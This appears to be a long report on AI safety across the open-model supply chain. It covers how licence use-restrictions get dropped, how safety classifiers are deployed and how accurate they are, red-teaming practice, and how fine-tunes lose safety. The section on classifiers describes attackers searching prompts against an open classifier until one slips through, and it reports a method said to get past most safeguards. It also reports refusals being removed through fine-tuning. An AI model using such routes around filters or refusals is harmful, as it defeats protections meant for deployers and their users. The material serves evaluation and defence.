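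Probably not all of these are breaches. A typical project of this kind names the model in a line of code instead of including a copy, and the program downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. Meta imposes its duties on people who distribute Llama, make it available, or offer a product that "contains" it. A programmer who published only the name could reasonably argue that they had done none of these things. Jewitt and colleagues expect that a stricter legal analysis would find more conflicts, particularly where several licences combine, but their method can't distinguish projects that include a copy of the model from those that only name it.

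The conflict rate may also fall without developers behaving any better. If they switch from Llama 3 to Muse Glimmer, a repeat of this audit would find fewer conflicts because Muse Glimmer's newer licence has no use restrictions to leave out when they pass the model on.

### One chain, step by step

Suppose the hobbyist's model is a fine-tune of Llama 3.2. She uploads it as "friendly support model, v2" and selects Apache 2.0 as the licence. A programmer then builds a chat widget for small businesses, packages her weights with it and publishes both under the MIT licence. The salon company installs the widget. The table shows which duties each of them would learn about from the licence on the copy they received.

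| Duty | Llama 3.2, from Meta | Fine-tune labelled Apache 2.0 | Widget labelled MIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow Meta's usage policy | Yes | No | No |
| Pass on Meta's agreement | Yes | No | No |
| Display "Built with Llama" | Yes | No | No |
| Begin the name of any derived model with "Llama" | Yes | No | No |
| Mark changed files | No | Yes | No |
| Keep copyright notices | Yes | Yes | Yes |

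The hobbyist drops the usage policy, along with everything else specific to Meta. If she had included the attribution notice that Meta requires, the programmer would have had to pass it on, because Apache 2.0 requires redistributors to keep the attribution notices in NOTICE files. The notice would have shown the salon company where the model came from, but it would not have added any restrictions, because the Apache licence treats such notices as information only.

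The programmer's MIT label also hides the duty to mark changed files. The label properly covers only his own code, and he must still meet the Apache 2.0 conditions for the weights he packaged. If his widget had instead fetched the hobbyist's model by name, he might have had no such duties, since Apache 2.0 doesn't count software that merely links to a work as a derivative of it.

Neither label cancels Meta's terms, because the hobbyist can't give away rights she doesn't have. If weights can be copyrighted, the salon company may be infringing Meta's copyright without knowing it. If they can't, the company probably has no obligations to Meta, because it never agreed to Meta's terms.

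### A dropped clause is not a forbidden use

Everyone in this chain is doing something harmless, and usage policies don't generally forbid telling customers when haircuts are available. An audit of licences would still record a violation for the salon's widget. It would record none for a fraudster who downloaded Llama directly from Meta, accepted the licence, kept every notice in place and used the model to write scam messages.

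These audits therefore measure how often terms are not carried over when models are passed on. They do not measure how often people break those terms, so the 35.5% figure is neither a rate of misuse nor a sign that misuse is common. Tests of deployed products and records of incidents are better evidence of how often misuse occurs.

The loss still does some damage, because people can't follow a policy they have never seen. It matters more for rules that go beyond the law than for the many that repeat the criminal law, since people already know that fraud, for example, is illegal. A two-person start-up building a symptom checker might well have arranged for a doctor to review its answers if it had read Alibaba's policy.

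### Ignorance, convenience or evasion

Developers might drop terms because they don't know about them, find them a nuisance to pass on, or want to escape the restrictions. The best evidence for choosing among these explanations comes from licences without use restrictions.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. In 28,724 of these chains, the dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause licence. These licences require very little, chiefly that people who redistribute the work include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Yet 95.8% of the 4,077 models in these permissively licensed chains lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice.

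The researchers then traced the few models that had both to the applications that used them. Of 2,104 links between a model and an application, 121 (5.75%) preserved the model's copyright notice. The researchers searched for the exact wording, so they would have missed notices that developers had rephrased, but rephrasing is unlikely to explain a loss of 94%.

Not all of this breaches a licence. A company that publishes its own model under MIT can't violate its own terms by forgetting to attach them, and a programmer who only names a model in code may have no notice to preserve. The figures do show how little licence paperwork reaches the next person, even when developers gain nothing by removing it, as with an MIT notice. If about 94% of applications lack harmless notices, the disappearance of Llama's terms can be explained without assuming that developers had a special motive to drop them.

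Ignorance can't be the whole explanation either. The same audit looked at 462 models and datasets on Hugging Face from 15 prominent organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, which have legal departments, and found both the licence text and a copyright notice for only seven. Habit seems a better explanation, since uploaders on Hugging Face usually declare a licence by filling in a field on the model card, while programmers on GitHub expect a separate licence file. In the audit, 93.4% of models had no such file, compared with 39.8% of applications.

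Jewitt and colleagues put more weight on another comparison, in which 74.2% of applications but only 3.2% of models were fully compliant. Part of that gap comes from how they identified licences. They took the models' licences from the label on Hugging Face but the applications' licences from the applications' own files, so an application without any licence text would rarely have entered the sample.

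Ignorance of the terms probably matters more for small developers than for Google. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, report that very few users of generative AI read the terms and even fewer understand their legal implications. Their remark concerns users in general, but a five-person company that sells booking software is more like those users than like a company with a legal department. Convenience also matters, even to experts. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), welcomed the model's "clean" Apache licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama ones. He plainly knew the old terms and preferred not to deal with them.

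Deliberate evasion surely happens. For example, Google's terms for Gemma prohibit sexual chatbots, so somebody who fine-tunes Gemma to make one has an obvious reason to choose a different label. If evasion were common, relabelling should be more frequent among models made for prohibited uses than among other fine-tunes of the same parent, but none of these audits compared the two groups. Jewitt and colleagues found 8,980 conflicts in which a permissively licensed application contained a non-commercial model. This is a hint of evasion, since a business gains from ignoring a ban on commercial use, but many of those applications may never have earned any money.

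Convenience and ignorance together probably account for most of the dropped terms. Jewitt and colleagues' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, so in most cases the developer had a compliant option. Platforms can make it easier to pass terms on. Databricks, which hosts models for business customers, publishes a table with links to each model's licence and usage policy. It leaves compliance to the customer, who may never open the links.

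### The case against use restrictions

Many open-source developers would say these terms should disappear. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, doesn't accept licences that restrict use in particular fields. A licence that bans military or medical uses, even for sensible reasons, isn't open source by that definition.

The practical reasons for this rule apply especially to small developers. A start-up without a lawyer can use Apache software because thousands of other companies have already worked out what the licence allows. Custom licences take that advantage away, because a product that combines three models could be subject to three different lists of restrictions.

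Henderson and Lemley also object to companies making the rules. They argue that private restrictions discourage good-faith research, limit competition and give companies something close to a copyright that the law never granted them. Alibaba's policy shows how such restrictions could affect research. Under the policy, users should avoid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but developers who follow a red-teaming guide have to make such attempts. A small company that tested Qwen conscientiously could therefore violate the policy by following safety guidance.

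Henderson and Lemley accept that their position leaves model creators without enforceable terms, and so with even fewer tools against harmful misuse. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit, and have creators rely more on technical safeguards. Chae and colleagues instead want a revised Apache licence with a usage policy attached. They concede that suppliers would struggle to detect violations or sue over them, so they propose that users acknowledge the terms before downloading and that platforms remove models linked to repeated misuse. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) takes a position between the two, treating RAIL licences as a useful statement of expectations that can't govern downstream harms on their own.

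The open-source objection is a strong argument against making usage policies binding, but a much weaker one against offering them as advice. Alibaba could link to its policy from every Qwen model card without changing the licence. The link might not bind anyone, and it would not stop the fraudster, who can ignore a licence just as easily. But the start-up with the symptom checker might learn from it that a doctor should review the answers.

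## Safety classifiers in applications

A safety classifier can block a fraudster's messages even if he ignores the usage policy. It is hard to find out whether small deployers use classifiers, because a classifier runs inside a company's own software and usually leaves no public trace.

### How a classifier fits into a chatbot

Suppose the salon company adds a classifier to its booking chatbot. The company's software passes each customer message to the classifier first. The classifier checks the message against a list of harms and returns a label, such as "unsafe", and sometimes a score. If the score reaches a threshold the company has chosen, the customer gets a refusal or perhaps the salon's phone number. Otherwise the message goes to the chatbot's model, which writes a reply. The software can check the reply too before the customer sees it.

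The score is usually a probability. With ShieldGemma, Google's classifier, the software combines the message with a written rule and a question about whether the message breaks it. The classifier assigns a raw score, z, to each possible next word, and the software uses the scores for "Yes" and "No":

p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

In an example for Google's *shieldgemma-9b*, a user requests 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" and the rule forbids harassment. The request scores 0.731, so a company with a threshold of 0.5 would block it, while one with a threshold of 0.8 would allow it. Either decision could be right, because the user might be planning to harass someone or writing a novel.

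According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, checking a user's message can stop a harmful request before the model responds, while checking the model's reply gives the model a chance to handle a worrying message safely. For example, if a customer mentions suicide while booking a haircut, the model might give her a helpline number, but a filter on her message could prevent that reply. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering messages prevented more violations than filtering replies but also caused more refusals.

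The company also has to decide what happens when the software can't read the classifier's output. Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard*, a guide to running Alibaba's classifier, describes software that blocks the message in that case. Blocking is the cautious choice, but a faulty classifier could then shut every customer out of the chatbot.

### The cost of filtering 10,000 messages a day

Suppose customers send a chatbot 10,000 messages a day and 0.5% of the messages, or 50, are harmful. A classifier that detects 90% of harmful messages catches 45 and misses 5. If it also flags 2% of the 9,950 harmless messages, that adds 199 false alarms. Only 18% of the 244 flagged messages are harmful.

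That percentage depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. If h is the share of messages that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

Share of flags that are correct = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

The table applies the formula to this example, to a service with ten times as many harmful messages, and to the rates Meta reports for Llama Guard 4.

| Case, with 10,000 messages | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
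| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% harmful, 90% detection, 2% false alarms | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| 5% harmful, same classifier | 450 | 50 | 190 | 70% |
| 0.5% harmful, Meta's rates for English (69% and 11%) | About 35 | About 15 | About 1,095 | 3% |
| 0.5% harmful, Meta's rates for seven other languages (43% and 3%) | About 22 | About 28 | About 299 | 7% |

Meta measured these rates on model replies in its own test set and weighted each category of harm equally. Conversations about haircuts are probably much easier to classify, so a salon should see far fewer than 1,095 false alarms. The lower detection rate outside English is more worrying. It is an average over seven languages, including Portuguese, so a salon with Portuguese-speaking customers could miss more than half of the harmful content.

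False alarms either take up staff time or lose the company goodwill. If an employee spends two minutes on each of the 244 flagged messages, the work takes about eight hours a day, which is one person's full-time job in a company of five. If no one reviews them, 199 harmless messages a day get a refusal, perhaps including one from a customer who asks about hair dye and misspells "dye" as "die".

The company can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more harmful messages. It needs labelled messages from its own customers to choose the threshold well. With 0.5% of messages harmful, someone would have to read about 20,000 of them to find 100 harmful ones.

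Public test results are a poor substitute for testing on a company's own examples. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can run in a strict mode, which treats borderline content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which lets it through. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) lists F1 scores for the smallest Qwen3Guard model. F1 combines the share of harmful content found with the share of flags that are correct. Strict mode scored higher than loose mode on one set of English prompts (90.8 against 76.9 out of 100) and lower on another (65.1 against 77.7). Without its own examples, a company can't know which set its customers' messages resemble.

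Computing is cheap by comparison. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* lists an older Llama Guard, run on Cloudflare's servers, at $0.484 per million input tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If each check uses 1,000 tokens, including the list of harms, checking 10,000 messages and 10,000 replies a day costs about $290 a month. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists one of OpenAI's classifiers at about $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. That classifier writes out its reasoning before it decides, but even with 200 tokens of reasoning per check, the same volume would cost only about $67 a month.

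The delay is modest too. Wang and Li report that 95% of checks with their own classifier took 274.6 milliseconds or less, so two checks should rarely add much more than half a second. Customers may notice the check on the reply more, because the software has to hold the reply until it is complete instead of showing it word by word. One version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by checking the text as the model writes it.

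### The main free tools in 2026

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. It checks text and images for 14 categories of harm, including violent crime and false information about elections. Users must accept Meta's licence and give their legal name, date of birth and organisation before downloading it.

ShieldGemma, Google's English-only classifier, comes in three sizes and is based on Gemma 2, which is now two generations old. Google warns that the classifier's results are highly sensitive to how a developer words the rules.

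With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, the developer writes the whole policy. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, explains that a company with its own rules previously had to collect examples of violations to train a classifier, then collect more and retrain it whenever the rules changed. With gpt-oss-safeguard, it can just edit the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the release as a research preview. The larger version fits on one H100, an expensive data-centre processor, while the smaller one needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory, according to LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*.

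This flexibility would suit the salon company, which could write a rule against revealing other clients' appointments. But a classifier that receives only the text can't determine whose appointment the chatbot is discussing. The company would do better to stop the chatbot from retrieving other clients' bookings.

Alibaba's classifier covers the most languages and has the smallest version. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, says the classifier supports 119 languages and dialects and comes in three sizes, starting at 0.6 billion parameters. It adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context, and deployers decide how to handle that content.

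NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for connecting classifiers and other checks to an application. NVIDIA describes five kinds of check, which cover the user's message, the course of the conversation, retrieved documents, the actions the model takes and the final reply. A developer sets them up in configuration files, partly in a special language, Colang. NVIDIA warns that the built-in checks may not suit every product. If the developer doesn't configure any checks, the toolkit passes messages straight to the model.

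OpenAI's moderation service may be the easiest option for a small team, because it runs on OpenAI's servers and there is nothing to install. Wang and Li call it the most widely adopted commercial moderation tool, but they say it is weaker in less common languages and doesn't let users choose categories or sensitivity. They had a reason to stress these limits, because they built a competing product.

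The same caution applies to their accuracy figures. On English replies, the smallest Qwen3Guard had an average F1 score of 78.3 in strict mode, compared with 60.3 for Llama Guard 4 and 56.8 for the middle-sized ShieldGemma. Part of the gap may reflect different definitions of harm. Meta doesn't publish comparisons with competitors' classifiers because competitors typically trained theirs on different policies.

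### What the download counts include

Hugging Face shows the number of downloads in the past month on each model's page. For Python packages, the pages *nemoguardrails* on pepy.tech and *llamafirewall* on PyPI Stats show downloads from PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages. LlamaFirewall is a Meta toolkit for detecting attacks on chatbots and AI agents.

| Tool | Downloads in a month | Date of count |
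| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen: Qwen3Guard, smallest version | 1,334,225 | June 2026 |
| pepy.tech: NeMo Guardrails | 479,164 | Late 2026 |
| Meta: Llama Guard 4 | 76,428 | May 2026 |
| OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 59,013 | June 2026 |
| PyPI Stats: LlamaFirewall | 6,256 | May 2026 |
| OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 5,595 | August 2026 |
| Google: ShieldGemma, middle version | 2,318 | September 2026 |

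The smallest Qwen3Guard had about 17 times as many downloads as Llama Guard 4, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had more than ten times as many as the larger one. These differences are only weak evidence that small teams are adopting the classifiers. Small teams may choose smaller models because they run on cheap hardware, but programmers also prefer small models for automated tests because they load quickly.

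Some of these downloads don't transfer the model. Hugging Face counts HEAD requests, which programs use to get information about a file without fetching it. A company with ten servers that restarted every hour and checked the model's settings file each time would produce 7,200 downloads a month, more than the total for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. The figure for NeMo Guardrails includes automated builds, in which a server reinstalls a project's packages, often whenever a programmer changes the code. Researchers who compare classifiers also add to the totals.

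Download counts can also understate use. A company that downloads Llama Guard once and uses it to check a million messages may add only one to the total, and a company that uses Cloudflare's copy adds nothing. LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, records 8,200 downloads of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard through its own site. OpenAI's moderation service may be the most popular tool, but the table leaves it out because customers don't download it.

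The best evidence that developers use safety tools is Falconsai's explicit-image detector, the most-downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data. It has 86 million parameters, about a seventh as many as the smallest Qwen3Guard, and does one job that many websites need. However, Laufer and colleagues suggest only that people "perhaps" use it for content moderation.

Its download count is also very unstable. Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025) put it at 50.8 million in the 28 days to 14 February 2025, while a Hugging Face listing from June 2026 shows 8.96 million. The fall could come from a few heavy automated users downloading it less, or from a change in how a popular program stores the file. Both seem more likely than over four-fifths of the websites using it having stopped filtering images.

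Not every download leads to a working filter. In a post on the forum of Drupal, a system for building websites, romulasry (2026) describes trying to use the detector to keep "bad images" off a site and getting an error instead. romulasry had reported the bug and emailed the maker of a video on the subject, but had received no reply to either. This attempt would probably have added to the download count without blocking any images.

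### What public code can add

Code is better evidence than downloads because it can show that a programmer connected a classifier to an application. GitHub can list the public projects that declare a package as a dependency, but NVIDIA's page for NeMo Guardrails doesn't display a count of them. Such a count would miss private code and calls to hosted services, and it would include projects that installed the toolkit without turning on any checks.

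NVIDIA may already have better data. By default, NeMo Guardrails tells the company how many checks an application has configured and which kinds are active, and NVIDIA promises to share adoption trends. These data could distinguish real use from installation alone. They would not show how many companies use the software, because it creates a new random identifier each time it starts and users can turn the reporting off.

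Thoughtworks reports "steady adoption" of NeMo Guardrails among teams building anything from simple chatbots to complex agents, and now gives the toolkit its "Adopt" rating. This is first-hand experience, but clients who can pay a large consultancy are unlikely to resemble the salon company.

*Rising Fast, Prone to Risk* (Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) examined 89 popular open-source applications built around language models, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub (the site's equivalent of likes). Of these, 79 use keys for hosted models, 54 can run models locally, and 46 can do both. The study recorded how each application handles logins, permissions, logging and data collection. It did not record whether each one filters content, so it gives no rate of classifier use.

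The rate at which these applications use safety classifiers would probably be hard to interpret. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found that 52 of the applications support only a single user, and the largest group is tools for programmers. A person who runs a coding assistant on her own laptop has little reason to filter her own messages. The 37 applications that can serve several users would be a fairer sample, but they are also prominent public projects and may differ from the private code of small businesses.

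The security findings are a reason to doubt that many of these projects filter carefully. Twenty of the applications that can run models locally have no access control, and two of those support multiple users. Developers who haven't added a login screen to a shared application seem unlikely to have tuned a classifier for it, though this is a guess because the evidence is about access control, not filtering.

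### What a deployer inherits from a hosted model

A deployer can get some protection without installing anything. An application built on a hosted model gets the refusals the supplier trained into the model, plus any checks the supplier runs on its own servers. Nolan reports that Anthropic, for example, uses small language models to check a larger model's outputs against written rules. The supplier can improve these checks without any work by the deployer.

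A downloaded model's only built-in safeguard is its training to refuse certain requests, which fine-tuning can weaken. In the 46 applications that work with both hosted and local models, a user who switches to a local model, perhaps for privacy, may lose the supplier's checks without realising it.

Even a hosted model doesn't come with every safeguard. A supplier can build instructions, warnings and links into its own chatbot that other companies' products built on the same model won't have. The supplier also doesn't know each deployer's rules, so its filters won't stop a salon's chatbot from promising a refund that the salon doesn't offer.

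It can be hard to tell which safeguards a deployer has, as a test of chatbots' election answers in October 2026 shows. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) describes the test, which covered seven chatbots and was done for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Overall, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, compared with one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had got similar results on the web interface.

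If Anthropic is right about the safeguards, companies that build on Claude get less protection than people who use Anthropic's own website, and some of those companies probably don't know it. This is compatible with the non-profit's account of the results, in which the website's extra safeguards made little difference to these questions. Either way, a small company that offers a chatbot for voters would have to check the answers itself.

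Adding a free classifier probably wouldn't solve the problem of false information about elections. Llama Guard 4 has a category for it, but Meta cautions that judging such content may require up-to-date factual knowledge. Meta recommends more complex systems for products where these errors matter.

### False confidence

Some security specialists worry that free classifiers will make companies feel safer than they are. David Krueger, an AI safety professor, told Nolan that publishing such models helps attackers as well as defenders. An attacker with a copy of a classifier can use software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts until one gets through, then send that prompt to a company's chatbot. Nolan adds that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

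Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, replied that determined attackers will probably succeed anyway. He said he and his colleagues had stumbled on a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He still considers free classifiers useful against less determined people. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute argued that openness leads to stronger defences in the long run, and that small enterprises couldn't train such a model themselves.

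For most small deployers, Trager's reply seems right. Few people will spend days attacking a booking chatbot, and a filter that stops someone who tries once and gives up is useful. A better reason to worry about false confidence is that classifiers make many mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. In Meta's own English tests, Llama Guard 4 missed about three in ten harmful replies. A company that installed it and then skipped testing could end up worse off than one that knew it had no filter. Nolan's article contains no evidence that companies behave this way. To find out, researchers would have to compare how much testing deployers do with and without a classifier.

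Nolan also quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who fears that adopting OpenAI's standards across the industry will entrench one company's view of safety. This objection applies less to gpt-oss-safeguard, whose users write their own policies, than to classifiers that come with a preset list of harms. Llama Guard 4's list, for example, includes specialised medical advice. If the start-up with the symptom checker installed Llama Guard 4 without changing the categories, the classifier could flag many of the answers the product is meant to give.

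## Red-teaming before release and outside tests of deployed products

The start-up with the symptom checker won't find out that its classifier blocks useful answers unless somebody tries the product before patients do. Red-teaming guides explain how to do this. It is hard to tell whether small teams follow them, because a test leaves no public trace unless the tester reports it. Release documents cover only the tests that developers choose to report, but outsiders can test finished products without anyone's cooperation.

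### What the guides ask for

Guides and tools differ in detail, but the work they involve is much the same. A team decides what counts as harm, has people or software try to provoke it, records the results, fixes the faults and runs the tests again.

Harm is hard to define. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) based ten testable rules on research, suppliers' usage policies and the EU's AI Act. The rules cover impersonation and unqualified medical advice, among other things. Users can replace them with their own, and the salon company would have to add one about other clients' appointments.

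The rules also have to be specific enough for two people to reach the same verdict. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots against OpenAI's policies, one of which reads "Don't compromise the privacy of others." The researchers expanded each policy into a list of forbidden acts, and three of them then judged 30 exchanges independently. Their agreement was 0.83 for direct requests but only 0.13 for requests framed as fiction or role-play, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Small developers will probably also struggle to agree on what counts as a failure, even with written criteria.

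Software can automate much of the remaining work. In Rodriguez and colleagues' method, a language model reads a chatbot's description, writes test messages to suit it and later judges the replies. PyRIT also automates attacks, though Microsoft designed it for security professionals. SimpleAudit, the tool used in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), records the models involved in each run, their settings, the version of the test scenarios, the full transcript and the verdict. Without these details, a team that retests its chatbot can't tell whether a better result came from the fix or from an easier test.

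### A week's work for a company of five

Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on computing to write test messages and judge replies for 782 chatbots, or just over a cent each. They estimate that paying a person to review one chatbot for five minutes would cost about $1.25 in wages.

Staff time is the larger expense. The table gives a rough budget for the salon company, assuming ten rules and 20 test messages per rule.

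| Task | Assumption | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree on the rules | Two people, half a day each | 8 |
| Generate and check 200 messages | Two minutes each | 7 |
| Connect the software to a test copy of the chatbot | One programmer, one day | 8 |
| Read the replies | Two minutes each | 7 |
| Fix the faults | One programmer, one day | 8 |
| Run the tests again and read the new replies | One minute each | 3 |

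The total is 41 hours, about one person's working week. These are guesses, and a first attempt would probably take longer. Later versions of the chatbot would need less work, because the company could reuse the rules and messages.

A week's testing would catch obvious faults but couldn't rule out rarer ones. If a chatbot passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

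Highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 200 clean replies, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chatbot's failure rate is 1.5%, but it rises to 14% for the 20 messages that test a single rule. The chatbot could therefore pass every test about other clients' appointments and still reveal an appointment in roughly one of every seven attempts.

### What large developers report

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* shows what well-known developers say about safety when they release a model. The researchers selected the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) in 2025. They read the documents for each organisation's most popular model family, as of October 2025. They also read the documents for six image and video models, chosen because earlier studies had linked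 them to deepfakes.

They looked for five safeguards suited to open-weight models and noted how much space each document gave them.

| Safeguard | Ten most-downloaded families | Six image and video models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing harmful material from training data | Six: Granite (a section); gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4 (a paragraph); Qwen3 and Gemma 3 (one to three sentences) | Two: FLUX and Wan (one to three sentences) |
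| Training the model to resist tampering | None | None |
| Testing the model after tampering | One: gpt-oss (a separate paper) | None |
| Releasing the model in stages | None | None |
| Methods for tracing copies and descendants | None | None |

Only nine of the 80 possible entries contain anything. Some of the passages counted in the first row describe safety training at a later stage, not the removal of harmful data, so even that row's count is too high.

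The review suggests three explanations for the blank entries: developers don't use the technique, they use it without reporting it, or no effective version exists yet. The third explanation is plausible for tamper resistance, since outside testers have usually defeated such training quickly. The review left out ordinary red-teaming, so it can't show whether DeepSeek, for example, tested its model for harmful answers before release.

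Small developers probably report even less than these organisations, most of which have far more money and staff. But most of the five safeguards are the job of whoever trains the original model. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model didn't choose the laboratory's training data, so we can infer little from her not reporting on it. Testing after tampering is more relevant to her, because fine-tuning alters the model. Of these organisations, only OpenAI had published such a test.

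The sample contains little evidence about the effect of developer size. A university group reported none of the five safeguards for LLaDA, but DeepSeek, LG and Z.ai also reported none for their models.

### Safety results for AI agents

The pattern is similar for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as filling in forms or updating customer records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card (a report on risks and tests) for the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

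Staufer and colleagues don't break these figures down by company size, and their inclusion criteria would make that difficult. An agent qualified only if it drew heavy public interest or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. They found safety information missing from 66% of the relevant fields for business-workflow agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents.

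The gap for business agents matters to small deployers, who may build on these platforms. HubSpot, for instance, lets companies create agents by filling in templates and leaves the customer to add safeguards specific to each agent. It reports that an outside firm tested its security but gives no method or results. A small business using the platform would have little information to help it decide which tests to run itself.

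Some developers may test without publishing anything. The index's first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), acknowledged that developers might have internal safety practices it couldn't discover. In that edition, 36% of developers answered requests for feedback, compared with 23% in the next. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to their narrower entry rules, since the first edition included academic groups, which had a high response rate. This is weak evidence that larger companies are not more forthcoming.

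### Chatbots in OpenAI's store

Outside tests don't depend on what developers publish, and they can reach very small deployers, such as the makers of custom GPTs. Custom GPTs are chatbots that people set up on OpenAI's models by writing instructions and uploading files, without fine-tuning. OpenAI reviews them before they appear in its GPT Store.

Rodriguez and colleagues searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and tested 782 of the chatbots they found. They sent each chatbot five direct requests tailored to its description, and counted it as failing if any reply broke OpenAI's policy. Overall, 58.7% failed. The rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of search terms and doesn't describe the store as a whole.

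Most of the failures came from the underlying models. The researchers sent 688 of the same sets of requests to GPT-4 without any customisation, and it failed on 52.6% of them, compared with 55.5% for the custom chatbots. A maker who followed a red-teaming guide to test her homework helper might well have found that it wrote whole essays on request. She could have added an instruction against this, but she couldn't have retrained GPT-4. A failed outside test therefore doesn't show that the maker ignored the guidance.

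The romantic chatbots are different because some of their makers clearly set out to build what OpenAI prohibits, and a testing guide would not have changed those makers' minds. OpenAI's enforcement also had little effect. Two weeks after the researchers reported their findings, only seven of the chatbots had disappeared from the store.

In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) studied medical chatbots in the same store. They collected details of 6,233 chatbots in January 2026, more than half of them from accounts that had published only one. They then sampled 1,500 and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro score each chatbot's name, description and suggested opening questions against OpenAI's policies. It scored 49.8% of the sample above the threshold for a likely violation.

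That percentage is about how makers present their chatbots, not what the chatbots tell patients. The threshold came from a procedure that always sorts scores into two groups, even if nearly all the chatbots are acceptable. However, human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the verdicts, so the division is not arbitrary.

The sample also over-represents popular chatbots, which had more violations. The rate was 54.3% among the 1,000 most used, 48.0% in a middle group of 250 and 33.6% in a bottom group of 250. If the two smaller groups are typical of the remaining chatbots, the rate for all 6,233 lies between about 37% and 49%.

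In a separate test, the researchers asked each chatbot a diagnostic question five times and had Gemini score the answers for accuracy and completeness. About a quarter of the chatbots scored 0.8 or less out of 1. Five scored zero because they declined to give medical advice, though under OpenAI's policy they may have behaved better than the rest.

Only 73 of the 170 medical chatbots that could send data to outside services had a privacy policy that a user could open. This is the study's most solid result because it required no judgement about content. Most of these makers hadn't provided a working link, which takes far less effort than red-teaming.

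### Fine-tunes compared with their parent models

The hobbyist trained her model on customer-service conversations, and *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes a very similar experiment. The researchers fine-tuned several open models on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages, then sent them a standard set of harmful requests. On average, the original models gave a strong refusal to 42.6% of the requests, but this fell to single digits after fine-tuning. The damage was worst when the training messages contained personal information.

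Models that people have published show smaller and less consistent changes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight relatives of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with that model. On average, the relatives scored 4.9 points lower for safety on a 100-point scale. One of the eight was Meta's own earlier version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points and the median 2.0. One fine-tune lost 14.2 points, while another gained 6.2. In a smaller group based on Qwen, safety did not fall on average, but the models refused more harmless requests.

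Han and Takahashi chose these models mainly from those with good model cards and deliberately included some unsafe variants, so they are not a random sample. One variant, whose maker had tried to remove its refusals, lost only 1.9 points. This suggests that the safety score is a fairly coarse measure, at least for models this small.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) paired 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often than their counterparts, and the overall difference was not significant. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes. Harmless fine-tuning often caused large changes in safety, but the same model could improve on one test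 and get worse on another.

Some of this variation comes from the tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that safety scores changed with details of the training and testing, often substantially. Even models trained on the same data with the same settings scored differently when the random starting point changed, so a two-point loss could be noise. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can make a model produce incoherent text, which automated judges don't assess reliably.

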